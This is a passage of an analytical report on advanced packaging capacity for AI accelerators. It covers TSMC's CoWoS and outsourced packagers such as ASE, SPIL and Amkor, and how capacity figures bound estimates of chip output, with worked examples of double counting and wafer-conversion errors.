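# Advanced Packaging Capacity Outside TSMC's CoWoS and Its Effect on Estimates of AI Chip Production

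## How packaging capacity is used to limit estimates of AI chip output

Advanced packaging is the stage of chipmaking that joins several pieces of silicon into one unit, with much denser connections between them than an ordinary circuit substrate allows. Nearly all leading AI accelerators, the processors built to train and run AI models, go through this stage. The dominant process is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that also makes most of these processors.

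Companies such as Nvidia and Google do not publish how many accelerators they produce, so outside analysts estimate the number from the supply chain, often starting with TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Multiplying the number of wafers TSMC can package each month by the number of accelerators per wafer gives a limit on how many accelerators TSMC can package. Other companies offer the same kind of packaging or a close substitute, and whether an analyst can ignore them depends on how much capacity they have and what the estimate is for.

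### What an accelerator package contains

Chip factories make processors on round silicon wafers 300 mm across and then cut each wafer into individual chips, or dies. A die works only when mounted on a base that supplies power and carries signals. For most chips that base is a substrate, a small laminated board with copper wiring, and the die sits directly on it.

An AI accelerator contains several chips that must be connected. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, pairs two large processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Each HBM stack is a vertical stack of memory chips that gets its speed by exchanging data with the processor over more than a thousand lines at once. Copper wiring on a substrate is too coarse to fit that many lines between the processor and its neighbouring stacks. The packager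 therefore places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet (often silicon) with much finer wires, which sits on the substrate. Conventional packaging cannot reach the connection density that modern AI chips require, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of AI hardware and computing.

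Designers accept this complication because of the "memory wall", which De Vries-Gao (2025) describes in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the power demand of AI hardware. Processor speeds have improved faster than the rate at which memory can deliver data, and large AI models run into this limit early because they move enormous amounts of data. The industry addresses the problem by placing HBM a few millimetres from the processor.

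Engineers call the side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging. In 3D packaging, the dies are stacked. The two often occur together, since an HBM stack is itself a 3D structure inside a 2.5D package. Some 2.5D designs replace the full interposer with silicon bridges, small pieces of silicon that link two neighbouring dies only where they meet. TSMC does this work in its own plants, but outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies, known as OSATs, also package chips that other firms have made.

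### The bound

Every accelerator of this kind has to pass through an advanced packaging line, so the capacity of the lines caps the number of accelerators. This is an input-based bound, an upper limit on output derived from the supply of something that every unit needs. For a given month or year it reads:

N ≤ Σᵣ (Cᵣ × Pᵣ × Yᵣ)

N is the number of finished packages. The sum runs over every route r by which a manufacturer could package an accelerator. For each route, C is the capacity in wafers, P is the number of packages per wafer before defects, and Y is the yield, the fraction of packages that survive the packaging process.

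Analysts know the yield, Y, fairly well. Chen (2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*) reported a yield above 98% for TSMC, and Epoch AI uses 95–99% for the mature form of CoWoS with a single silicon interposer. The number of packages per wafer, P, varies much more because it falls as packages grow. De Vries-Gao gives 29 packages per wafer for Nvidia's Hopper generation, 16 for AMD's MI200 series and 12 for AMD's larger MI300 series. The number of chips a line can package therefore depends on which chips they are. A line that handles 10,000 wafers a month can package 290,000 Hoppers or 120,000 MI300s in that time, before defects.

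De Vries-Gao applied the formula to TSMC's packaging capacity alone. Analysts had estimated TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 327,400 wafers in 2024, including 158,059 for Nvidia. He assigned 43,000 of Nvidia's wafers to Blackwell, which uses CoWoS-L, a newer and more complex variant. The remaining 115,059 wafers, at 29 packages each, give about 3.34 million Hopper devices.

Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that one CoWoS-L wafer could produce 14 Blackwell devices. De Vries-Gao doubted the yield and halved that to seven to be conservative, arriving at 301,000 devices. Using seven helps avoid overstating AI's electricity use, but an estimate of maximum chip output should use 14, which gives 602,000 devices.

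The choice of P is at least visible to a reader. A missing route is harder to spot, because nothing in the arithmetic looks wrong. Suppose the world has two packaging plants. Plant A handles 10,000 wafers a month and plant B handles 2,000, and each wafer gives 15 packages at a 95% yield:

- Plant A: 10,000 × 15 × 0.95 = 142,500 packages
- Plant B: 2,000 × 15 × 0.95 = 28,500 packages
- Both: 171,000 packages

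An analyst who knows only about plant A reports that world output cannot exceed 142,500 packages a month. If both plants run at 95% of capacity, they make 162,450 packages a month, 14% more than the reported maximum. Better data on plant A would not have prevented this error, because 142,500 is a correct limit on plant A's output. The analyst mistakenly used it as a limit on world output.

The incomplete figure can also exceed real output by luck. If there is only enough HBM that month for 120,000 accelerators, HBM is the binding constraint, meaning the input that runs out first, and output stays below the analyst's 142,500. In a month when memory is plentiful, output could exceed that number.

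Adding capacities together can also overstate the total. The sum is valid only if the packaging routes are separate. If plant B only finishes wafers that plant A started, adding B's capacity counts the same packages twice. Different companies can perform different steps of CoWoS, as the next section explains.

### Three uses of one capacity figure

A statement such as "TSMC can package 70,000 wafers a month" appears in three kinds of argument, and omitting a packaging route weakens each in a different way.

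When an estimate of packaging capacity is used as an upper bound on AI chip output, only underestimating capacity can make the bound invalid. The analyst should therefore take the high end of every range, since a loose bound is still valid. Leaving out a packaging route lowers the estimate, and even a small omission means the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. An analyst who can show that the missing routes are small can add a margin to cover them.

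A central estimate of output uses middle values and a guess at how full the packaging lines run. Omitting a packaging route lowers this estimate in proportion to the route's share of the total, one sixth in the example above. Other errors may offset part of this, because an estimate based on nominal capacity is too high if lines are partly idle or new tools come up slowly. De Vries-Gao's article presents TSMC's CoWoS limit as a way to evaluate "maximum production output", then uses the resulting device counts to estimate actual power demand. That was defensible for 2023 and 2024 because, by TSMC's account, demand exceeded what it could package, so actual output was close to the maximum. His total of 6.7 GW for all accelerator modules made in those two years scales up Nvidia's and AMD's 3.8 GW according to their share of TSMC's capacity, so it excludes any accelerators packaged elsewhere.

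An analyst can also use the capacity figure as the denominator of a market share. If a designer takes 6,000 of plant A's 10,000 wafers, an analyst who knows only about plant A puts its share at 60%, when its share of the world's 12,000 wafers is 50%. The error grows if the analyst estimates the designer's wafers from chip sales, as is usually necessary, because sales include chips that plant B packaged. A designer that uses 6,000 wafers at A and 1,000 at B then appears to have 70% of the market, when its true share is 58%. In a tight year, the designers' shares could add up to more than 100%.

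Shares like these now bear on policy. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using its data to test a condition in recent US licensing policy for the H200, an Nvidia Hopper-generation chip: exports to China must not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. The test would convert the exported chips into wafers and HBM and compare those amounts with global supply. If the supply estimate omits working production lines, the exports' share will look larger than it is.

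### Epoch AI's method

Epoch's AI Chip Components explorer is the most complete public example of how capacity figures are used. It launched in May 2026 and covers each quarter from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. It estimates how much of the total supply of advanced logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS wafers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed. The explorer therefore uses CoWoS capacity mainly to calculate shares of supply, but readers can also multiply the same supply series by the number of chips per wafer to get an upper bound on chip output.

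TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so supply-side estimates start without that figure, and no one can work it out from the company's spending. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how much of the capital budget goes to advanced packaging alone. C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, answered that packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together take 10–20%, and declined to be more specific. On a budget of $60–64 billion, that is between $6 billion and nearly $13 billion for all of these items combined.

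Epoch AI therefore relies on year-end capacity figures, in wafers per month (wpm), that industry analysts report through SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes. The two right-hand columns below come from averaging each pair of consecutive year-end figures and multiplying by twelve.

| Year-end | Low anchor (wpm) | High anchor (wpm) | Wafers in the year, low | Wafers in the year, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
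| 2023 | 13,000 | 16,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 288,000 | 336,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 | 75,000 | 600,000 | 690,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000 | 110,000 | 930,000 | 1,110,000 |

Epoch does essentially the same thing month by month. It draws a straight line between the anchors, reads off a capacity for each month, and adds the months up into quarters. This assumes that TSMC's capacity grows smoothly, but tools arrive in batches and a new building opens on a particular date. The straight line is adequate as a central estimate but a poor choice for a bound.

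If TSMC had installed all of its 2025 expansion in January, it could have packaged 75,000 × 12 = 900,000 wafers that year. A strict ceiling for 2025 must therefore be at least 900,000 wafers, 30% more than the high column shows.

Epoch estimates demand for CoWoS wafers by reversing the bound formula. It uses its chip sales estimates to compute CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield). To get packages per wafer, it lays out each accelerator's processor dies and HBM stacks, estimates the interposer size they need, and counts how many such interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. It also assumes that a chip is packaged about eight weeks before it is sold, so it assigns two thirds of each quarter's packaging demand to the previous quarter. Most of these inputs are ranges, and Epoch samples from them 10,000 times to produce a median and a 90% interval.

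Epoch estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 58.5% of supply. This implies a total near 645,000, in the middle of the range in the table. For 2024 it estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers, or 53.4% of supply, which implies a total of about 350,000. That is above the straight-line range and above the 327,400 that de Vries-Gao took from analysts. So even in hindsight, TSMC's own contribution to the sum is uncertain by about a tenth.

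Epoch also compares its wafer counts with outside estimates, and several are close. JP Morgan estimates 192,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2024 and 52,000 for AMD in 2025, compared with Epoch's 187,000 and 55,000. This is decent evidence that Epoch's demand estimates are sound, but it provides little support for the capacity estimates, partly because SemiWiki, whose market shares Epoch cites as a further check, also supplied most of the figures on which the capacity estimates are based.

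Epoch's range for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 may already be out of date. Industry estimates from TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware, put TSMC at more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, near the top of that range, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. China Times, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026), expects more than 130,000 in 2026, well above the range.

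### Counting TSMC as the world

Epoch AI estimates global logic wafer output by dividing its estimate of TSMC's output by TSMC's share of advanced capacity, 90% in the median case. It makes no similar adjustment for packaging. It defines CoWoS wafers as wafers "produced by TSMC" and describes the capacity as essentially under TSMC's control. Because CoWoS is the name of TSMC's own process, "global CoWoS supply" means TSMC's supply, though a reader could mistake it for the world's capacity to package AI accelerators.

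Leaving out packaging capacity other than TSMC's CoWoS was a reasonable simplification for the years that the explorer covers. De Vries-Gao found that Nvidia's Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell series, AMD's Instinct series and Google's Tensor Processing Units all used CoWoS, and that TSMC packaged all of them. The omitted capacity was small for those designers, and analysts had much better information about TSMC than about other packaging companies. Adding a rough guess for the rest might have made the estimates less accurate.

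Treating TSMC's packaging capacity as the ceiling on AI chip output becomes less accurate as a shortage continues, because customers turn to other suppliers. Yet analysts are most tempted to make this assumption when TSMC's capacity is tight. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that CoWoS has been short since 2023 and that customers have looked for other sources. TrendForce expects the shortage to ease slightly by 2027, partly because of that shift and TSMC's own expansion. In July 2026, Wei told analysts that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and that he welcomed alternatives because TSMC still sells the processor wafers when a rival packages the chips. Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026) reported the next day that outsourced packagers were adding capacity.

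A count of TSMC's CoWoS lines leaves out the following:

- ASE, which owns SPIL, and Amkor are OSATs, and TrendForce names SPIL and Amkor as beneficiaries of orders that TSMC could not absorb.
- Intel offers EMIB, which embeds silicon bridges in the substrate, and Foveros, which stacks dies on one another.
- Samsung has a 2.5D process of its own, I-Cube, and TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel's EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) mentions market speculation that Samsung could pick up some of the overflow.
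- Several smaller suppliers offer 2.5D packaging as well.
- Chinese lines package Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which Epoch's explorer does not track.

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, has agreed to make silicon interposers for CoWoS in the United States, with production due to ramp up in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC will use those interposers in its own process, so any capacity they add is already counted in TSMC's total, and GlobalFoundries is not a separate source of packaging capacity.

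## The steps of CoWoS and what counts as equivalent capacity

OSATs do the last steps of CoWoS for TSMC, and since August 2026 they have reportedly taken on more of the middle ones. Whether a line adds capacity depends on which steps it performs.

### From interposer wafer to finished package

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, set out the process for CoWoS-S, the version with a single silicon interposer:

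1. **Interposer wafer.** A chip factory takes a blank 300 mm silicon wafer, etches deep holes into it and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and signals down through the interposer. The factory then builds layers of fine copper wiring on top. The wafer has no transistors.
2. **CoW bonding.** A machine places processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, each on a grid of tiny solder-capped copper bumps, and an oven melts the solder to fix them.
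3. **Moulding and thinning.** The packager fills the gaps under the dies with resin, encases the dies in more resin and polishes the surface flat. It then turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, which exposes the buried ends of the vias.
4. **Bumping and dicing.** Larger solder bumps go onto the underside, and a saw cuts the wafer into modules. Each module holds the processors and memory of one accelerator.
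5. **oS mounting.** The packager solders each module to its own package substrate.
6. **Test.** The finished package goes through electrical testing before shipment.

The product moves through the factory as a wafer until dicing and as single modules afterwards, so the capacity of a CoW line is naturally counted in wafers and that of an oS line in units. Accounts differ on where the CoW step ends. Patel and colleagues group bumping and dicing with the oS step, while Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC put bumping in the CoW step in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*. A report that a company "does oS" therefore leaves some doubt about whether it also dices.

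Mistakes cost most during bonding. If a module fails, the packager loses the processor dies and the HBM already attached to it. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, wrote that OSATs are less keen than foundries to offer such work partly because they would have to throw away very expensive silicon while earning thinner margins. He added that TSMC could at the time check its wafers only optically before dicing.

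### Which steps TSMC passes on

TSMC began by outsourcing the end of the process. According to SMM's *New cooperation model?* (2021), it did only the CoW step for some high-performance chips made in small batches and left the oS step to OSATs. Two years later, in an article by Shilov, Dan Kochpatcharin, who ran design infrastructure at TSMC, described the arrangement as "we do CoWoS, and OSATs do substrate". By then, TSMC had qualified ASE and SPIL.

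The division of work changed in August 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026), which relays the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that TSMC decided to outsource much more of the CoW step, to ASE among others. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* dates the start to the beginning of that month. ETNews reports that TSMC had outsourced small volumes of CoW work before then, while Asia Business Daily reports that it had outsourced none. An undated Commercial Times report, also relayed by TrendForce, supports ETNews, saying that TSMC handed over selected products with simpler wiring layers. All of these accounts rest on unnamed industry sources.

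In a second arrangement, called full-process packaging, TSMC does none of the packaging. TrendForce cites a Mirror Daily report that ASE and SPIL, with backing from customers such as AMD, are building their own CoW lines. TSMC would make the processor wafers and ship them straight to ASE or SPIL, which would do everything from bonding to mounting.

### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in the interposer. Interposer sizes are compared in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Hu and colleagues put it at about 830 mm².

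CoWoS-S uses one piece of silicon. If that piece is larger than a reticle, it requires several exposures joined at their edges, a technique called stitching. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page lists a maximum of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm², for CoWoS-S and recommends the other two versions for larger sizes.

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper wiring, known as redistribution layers. Its wires are coarser, at 2 micrometres wide, but the material flexes, which relieves stress on the solder joints. It has been in volume production since 2023.

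CoWoS-L combines the two ideas. TSMC places small silicon bridges on a temporary carrier wafer, fills the space around them with moulding compound and adds redistribution layers above and below. According to Hu and colleagues, TSMC uses bridges because stitching more than four exposures greatly slows production, and a single silicon interposer large enough to need that many is more likely to contain a defect. Their test package had three processor dies and eight HBM stacks on a 43 by 58 mm interposer containing more than ten bridges.

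Nvidia's Hopper chips use CoWoS-S. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* reports that, as production moved to Blackwell, chief executive Jensen Huang said the company would convert its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. A forecast that adds new CoWoS-L lines to an unchanged number of CoWoS-S lines would count the converted lines twice.

### The counting rule

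A line counts as extra capacity only if it can add finished packages. For CoWoS and its close copies, the easiest way to apply this test is to add up every company's CoW bonding capacity and ignore the other steps, because every package goes through CoW bonding exactly once.

Suppose TSMC's CoW lines can process 100,000 wafers a month, and consider three other companies' lines.

TSMC does the chip-on-wafer (CoW) step for 100,000 wafers. It mounts the modules from 60,000 of them on substrates (oS) and sends the other 40,000 wafers' worth to ASE for that step. The total is still 100,000 wafers, because TSMC's CoW figure already includes the modules sent to ASE. Adding ASE's 40,000 would overstate the total by 40%.

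SPIL has a line that does both CoW and oS, and it can take 5,000 wafers a month from bare interposer to finished package. None of these wafers pass through a TSMC packaging line, so they bring the total to 105,000 a month.

UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes 5,000 interposer wafers a month, and SPIL bonds dies to them. This arrangement is normal for an OSAT. Patel and colleagues note that ASE and Amkor must buy their silicon interposers or bridges from a foundry such as UMC. Together, UMC and SPIL add 5,000 wafers a month to capacity. If UMC can deliver only 3,000 interposer wafers a month, they add 3,000, however many bonding machines SPIL has.

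In a fourth arrangement, which is harder to spot in published numbers, TSMC hires an OSAT to do CoW bonding. The OSAT's line adds real capacity, but the same wafers can appear under both companies' names. TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement in June 2026 under which TSMC will buy advanced packaging and testing services from Amkor in Arizona. TSMC would presumably sell that work to its own customers as part of a TSMC order. If TSMC has 100,000 wafers of its own capacity and hands another 5,000 to a partner, one analyst may report 105,000 for TSMC and another 5,000 for the partner. Adding the two gives 110,000, but the correct total is 105,000.

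The remedy is to count each wafer at the building where it is bonded, but published figures often don't allow this. For example, TrendForce cites a projection that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will reach 130,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether that includes outsourced wafers.

### When mounting is the bottleneck

Counting only the CoW step assumes that oS capacity is plentiful. If it isn't, the result of the first case changes. Suppose the world can bond 100,000 wafers a month but can mount the modules from only 90,000, so unmounted modules pile up. If ASE then opens an oS line that can handle another 10,000 wafers' worth a month, world output rises by that amount, even though ASE bonds nothing. A new line that did only CoW bonding would not raise output until mounting capacity also grew.

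Both situations fit one expression, provided that packagers can ship modules freely between plants:

N ≤ min(Σ B, Σ M)

B is each plant's bonding capacity and M its mounting capacity, both in packages. The minimum can't exceed the sum of B or the sum of M, so total CoW capacity is a valid ceiling whichever step is short, though it is looser than necessary when mounting is short. Using total mounting capacity as the ceiling is riskier. An analyst who misses some oS lines will report a ceiling that real output can exceed, and oS lines are easier to miss because more companies have them.

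Most of the evidence suggests that capacity is tighter for bonding than for the substrate work. In 2023 Shilov described TSMC's own capacity as the bottleneck when ASE and SPIL were already qualified for the substrate work. TSMC would have little reason to outsource CoW if modules were already waiting to be mounted. ETNews also expects the OSATs to spend mainly on bonding and dicing machines in their new investment.

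The bottlenecks further downstream are less clear. Yole Group's *Status of the Advanced Packaging Industry 2026* (2026) lists advanced testing and raw materials for substrates, particularly the T-glass made by the Japanese company Nittobo, among the critical ones. More oS lines would not relieve a shortage of substrate material. Such a shortage would hold back TSMC, the OSATs and Intel together, because EMIB packages need substrates too. It is better to treat substrate material as a separate input with its own limit.

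### Why a wafer is not a fixed amount of packaging

The number of packages per wafer depends mostly on interposer area, and a common approximation for round wafers is:

packages per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one interposer. The first term is the wafer's area divided by A. The second term allows for the interposers that the round edge cuts off, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square interposer.

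The formula can be checked against Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives its processor die as 814 mm² and shows six memory positions around it. Epoch AI assumes 121 mm² for each HBM stack. The die and six stacks total 1,540 mm², for which the formula gives 29 packages per wafer, the same as de Vries-Gao's figure for Hopper. The match is a little closer than it should be, because an interposer has to be somewhat larger than the chips on it. With 10% more area, the formula gives about 25.

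For larger interposers, the formula gives about 13 packages per wafer at 2,700 mm², the limit of CoWoS-S, and about 5 at 4,700 mm². The hardware site Fudzilla reports that TSMC planned a 4,719 mm² interposer for a later CoWoS-L. It also mentions a 7,885 mm² version, for which the formula gives barely one package.

That last result is wrong because the edge allowance, which works for hundreds of small dies, fails for a handful of large ones. Drawing the rectangles on a circle shows this. The last column below leaves a 3 mm rim unused, as Epoch AI does for logic wafers, and uses a plain grid that a saw can cut in straight lines.

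| Interposer | Area (mm²) | Packages by the formula | Packages that fit in a simple grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43 × 58 mm (test package of Hu and colleagues) | 2,494 | 15 | 20 |
| 45 × 60 mm | 2,700 | 13 | 16 |
| 68.6 mm square | 4,700 | 5 | 9 |
| 88.8 mm square | 7,885 | 1 | 5 |

The last three shapes are examples, and the count changes with the proportions. An interposer of 60 by 79 mm has nearly the same area as the 4,700 mm² square, but only eight fit in such a grid. Saw lanes and test structures also take up some room on real wafers.

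Published figures for large packages fall between or near the values in the two columns. Morgan Stanley's figure of 14 per wafer for Blackwell is above the 12 that the formula gives for 3.5 reticles, the size of TSMC's first CoWoS-L. De Vries-Gao's figure of 12 for AMD's MI300 looks more like a formula result.

The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, and 2.165 million wafers of CoWoS demand. The forecast appears in *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, an article on 聯合新聞網, the news site of Taiwan's United Daily News. It implies an average of 10.3 accelerators per wafer. The true average must be higher, because some of the wafers carry server processors. Packages of 5.5 reticles, about 4,600 mm², are already in volume production, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026). An average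 above 10 is hard to reconcile with five packages per wafer at that size unless most 2027 accelerators are much smaller.

An analyst who wants an upper limit should use the grid count or the best available layout, because at 4,700 mm² the formula gives a "maximum" of little more than half of what a wafer can hold. That error is larger than most estimates of the capacity missing from a TSMC-only count.

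A smaller ambiguity is whether a figure counts wafers entering the line or finished wafers leaving it. Asia Business Daily's estimate of 90,000–120,000 wafers a month for TSMC counts wafers entering the line. If capacity rises from 70,000 to 135,000 wafers a month over a year, as the projection relayed by TrendForce implies, Epoch AI's eight-week lag means finished output at any moment trails input by roughly 10,000 wafers a month.

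### Converting bridges and panels

Intel's EMIB needs no interposer wafer, because the dies go straight onto the substrate. To express its output in CoWoS-equivalent wafers, an analyst has to estimate how many wafers the same packages would have needed at TSMC. The calculation is Epoch AI's conversion from chips to wafers, but it now applies to a hypothetical CoWoS version of the same accelerator, so the analyst must guess the interposer size, packages per wafer and yield. Ignoring defects, 100,000 EMIB packages a month equal 6,250 wafers by the grid count or 7,700 by the formula if each package would have needed a 2,700 mm² interposer, and 11,100 or 20,000 if each would have needed 4,700 mm². Estimates for the same physical output therefore vary by about a factor of three.

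The conversion breaks down for packages too large to fit on a wafer. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that Intel had shown a 240 by 240 mm test package for EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB. The package's diagonal is 339 mm, so it would not fit on a 300 mm wafer.

The OSATs' bridge processes are easier to compare with CoWoS. *Advanced Packaging Part 2* (Patel, 2022) describes ASE's FOEB as bridges and wiring layers built on a temporary glass carrier, which ASE later removes with a laser. ASE still attaches the dies to an interposer-like layer before attaching that layer to the substrate, so the CoW and oS steps both have counterparts. The size and shape of the carrier that each reported "wafer" refers to need checking.

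The number of wafers that a rectangular panel is equivalent to depends on the size of the interposer. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Panel-Level Packaging* mentions panels of 310, 600 and 650 mm on a side at various companies. A 310 mm panel has an area of 96,100 mm², which is 1.36 times that of a 300 mm wafer. But it fits sixteen 68.6 mm interposers where a wafer fits nine, a ratio of 1.8, because square panels waste less of their edge. ASE's own analysis, quoted in the same article, found little difference in utilisation between a wafer and a 300 mm panel for small interposers, and a clear gain for panels when interposers are larger than 3.5 reticles. A single conversion factor per panel is therefore wrong for some products. It also assumes that a panel line processes panels as quickly, and with as few failures, as a CoWoS line processes wafers, but new panel lines may be slower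 and have more failures.

Converting everything into packages of a stated size is simpler than giving the final total in wafers. CoWoS-equivalent wafers are still useful for comparing a supplier with TSMC if the interposer area and the count per wafer are given with them.

### What analysts' categories include

A published capacity total may include or exclude the same packaging lines depending on its label, and each label also covers chips that are not AI accelerators.

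| Label | Lines it covers | Other chips it takes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoWoS | In Epoch AI's usage, TSMC's lines only; some press reports also use the name for OSAT lines | Programmable chips, supercomputer processors, server processors, network chips |
| CoWoS-like | In DIGITIMES's usage, ASE with SPIL, and Amkor | Mainly server processors in the 2027 forecast |
| 2.5D | TSMC, OSATs, Intel's EMIB and similar processes | Everything in the two rows above |
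| Advanced packaging | All of the above plus fan-out, system-in-package and other 3D work | Phone, consumer, car and industrial chips |

Epoch AI reserves the name CoWoS for TSMC, but some sources use it more broadly. The Commercial Times report relayed by TrendForce uses the phrase "ASE's CoWoS capacity". TrendForce's own research keeps TSMC's lines separate. The contents page of its *2026 Global AI Packaging* (2025) lists one table for the capacity of the major 2.5D suppliers and another for TSMC's CoWoS capacity by type.

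Yole Group, using a broad definition, values the advanced packaging market at more than $100 billion. Most growth figures for "advanced packaging" refer to a similarly broad total. They are of little use for estimating accelerator production, because a company can greatly expand its phone-chip packaging without gaining the ability to attach HBM stacks.

Analysts can also classify the same chip differently. Patel reported in 2022 that AMD's MI200 used ASE's FOEB, but de Vries-Gao counts it as TSMC's CoWoS. If Patel is right, the assumption that TSMC packaged everything was not quite true even before the shortage.

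Chips other than accelerators have always used CoWoS. The first customer product on TSMC's own timeline was Xilinx's programmable chips, in 2012. Non-accelerator chips took up little of the capacity in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of it. The other 13% also includes idle lines, accelerators from other designers and estimation error. The share going to non-accelerator chips will probably grow. 聯合新聞網's *CoWoS 與 SoIC 應用今年起大幅擴張 台積推進混合封裝 日月光借勢崛起* (2026) reports DIGITIMES's view that from 2026 CoWoS is spreading to server processors, switches, routers and AI chips for devices outside the data centre.

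This matters most for the "CoWoS-like" label. DIGITIMES forecasts demand for 466,000 such wafers at ASE and Amkor in 2027, which is 22% of its figure for TSMC. It attributes the growth to two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. Raising an estimate of accelerator output by 22% would therefore be a mistake, but the forecast is still relevant because moving server processors to other companies can free TSMC capacity for accelerators. Suppose TSMC bonds 100,000 wafers a month, of which 10,000 carry server processors. If ASE takes over all the server processors, TSMC can use those 10,000 wafers for accelerators, and accelerator output can rise by 11% even though ASE packages no accelerators.

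A central estimate should include the capacity of all the interchangeable lines, minus the wafers that other chips will use. A ceiling should subtract those wafers only where something prevents the line from switching to accelerators, such as a lack of equipment for attaching HBM or a contract that reserves the line for another product.

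## Outsourced CoWoS-style packaging at ASE, SPIL and Amkor

ASE, the world's largest outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), expects to earn more than $4 billion in 2026 from packaging and testing leading-edge chips. Most of that money comes from testing and from mounting modules that TSMC has already bonded, which adds nothing to the world's packaging capacity. Only about $300 million comes from full-process packaging. Amkor, an American OSAT, discloses less about this kind of work, so its contribution is harder to estimate.

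### From rush orders to full-process lines

TSMC's overflow became public in June 2023, when Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported, as relayed by Mynavi News, that TSMC had passed part of its CoWoS work to ASE after Nvidia and other customers placed large rush orders for AI chips. Neither company commented, though Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had just told shareholders that demand for advanced packaging far exceeded what TSMC could handle. People in the industry guessed that CoWoS earned a gross margin of 20–30%. ASE's average was 14–15%, so the overflow was attractive to ASE even if TSMC kept the most profitable part.

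ASE now reports this work as LEAP (leading-edge advanced packaging), a category that also includes testing. LEAP revenue was $0.6 billion in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025, according to StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's February 2026 earnings call. ASE's forecast for 2026 was $2.6 billion in late 2025, and the company has raised it at every call since, to $3.2 billion in February, $3.5 billion in the spring, more than $3.7 billion in July and $4 billion in October. ASE expects LEAP revenue to double again in 2027.

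Tien Wu, ASE's chief operating officer, attributed the February increase to factory space. He said ASE had a clearer view of how much space it would have, and that demand was "far beyond the capacity that we're capable of building". The company was building new factories and buying existing ones, some with clean rooms already installed. In July it said that installing equipment and finishing buildings still limited its growth. Because customers would fill more lines if ASE had them, LEAP revenue is a fair guide to how much capacity ASE has in use.

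ASE's chief financial officer, Joseph Tung, said in February that the company would triple its full-process revenue in 2026, to about 10% of LEAP. He said several customers were involved but expected meaningful revenue only late in the year. Full-process lines took time because they need large sets of paired equipment, and ASE was still tuning and qualifying them in the spring, according to a machine-written summary of the next call (MarketBeat, 2026). By November ASE's yields were good enough for volume shipment, according to 聯合新聞網's *日月光10月營收威風！業績連四月攻頂 先進封測躍集團投資重心*. ASE kept its 2026 target at $300 million and expected more than $1 billion in 2027.

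On the February call, Wu denied that full-process work put ASE in competition with TSMC. He said the foundry has the "first right" to develop each new 2.5D or 3D configuration, and that both the foundry and its customers want a second source. He expected TSMC to share technology with ASE for the full process as well as for the oS step. Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research made a similar point to 聯合新聞網 in July 2026, saying that outsourcing simpler or standardised packaging lets TSMC concentrate on the most profitable work.

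If they are right, OSATs will tend to use their full-process capacity for products that TSMC is content to give up. This matters for accelerator estimates because the largest accelerators are the products TSMC is least likely to give up.

### The OSATs' own processes

An OSAT that packages a chip from start to finish needs its own process, because CoWoS belongs to TSMC. Like TSMC's three versions of CoWoS, the OSATs' processes differ in what carries signals between the dies. Several are fan-out processes, in which the packager builds layers of fine wiring that extend beyond the edges of the dies and serve as an interposer.

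| Process | Company | What connects the dies | Closest TSMC version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FOCoS (Fan-Out Chip on Substrate) | ASE | Redistribution layers | CoWoS-R |
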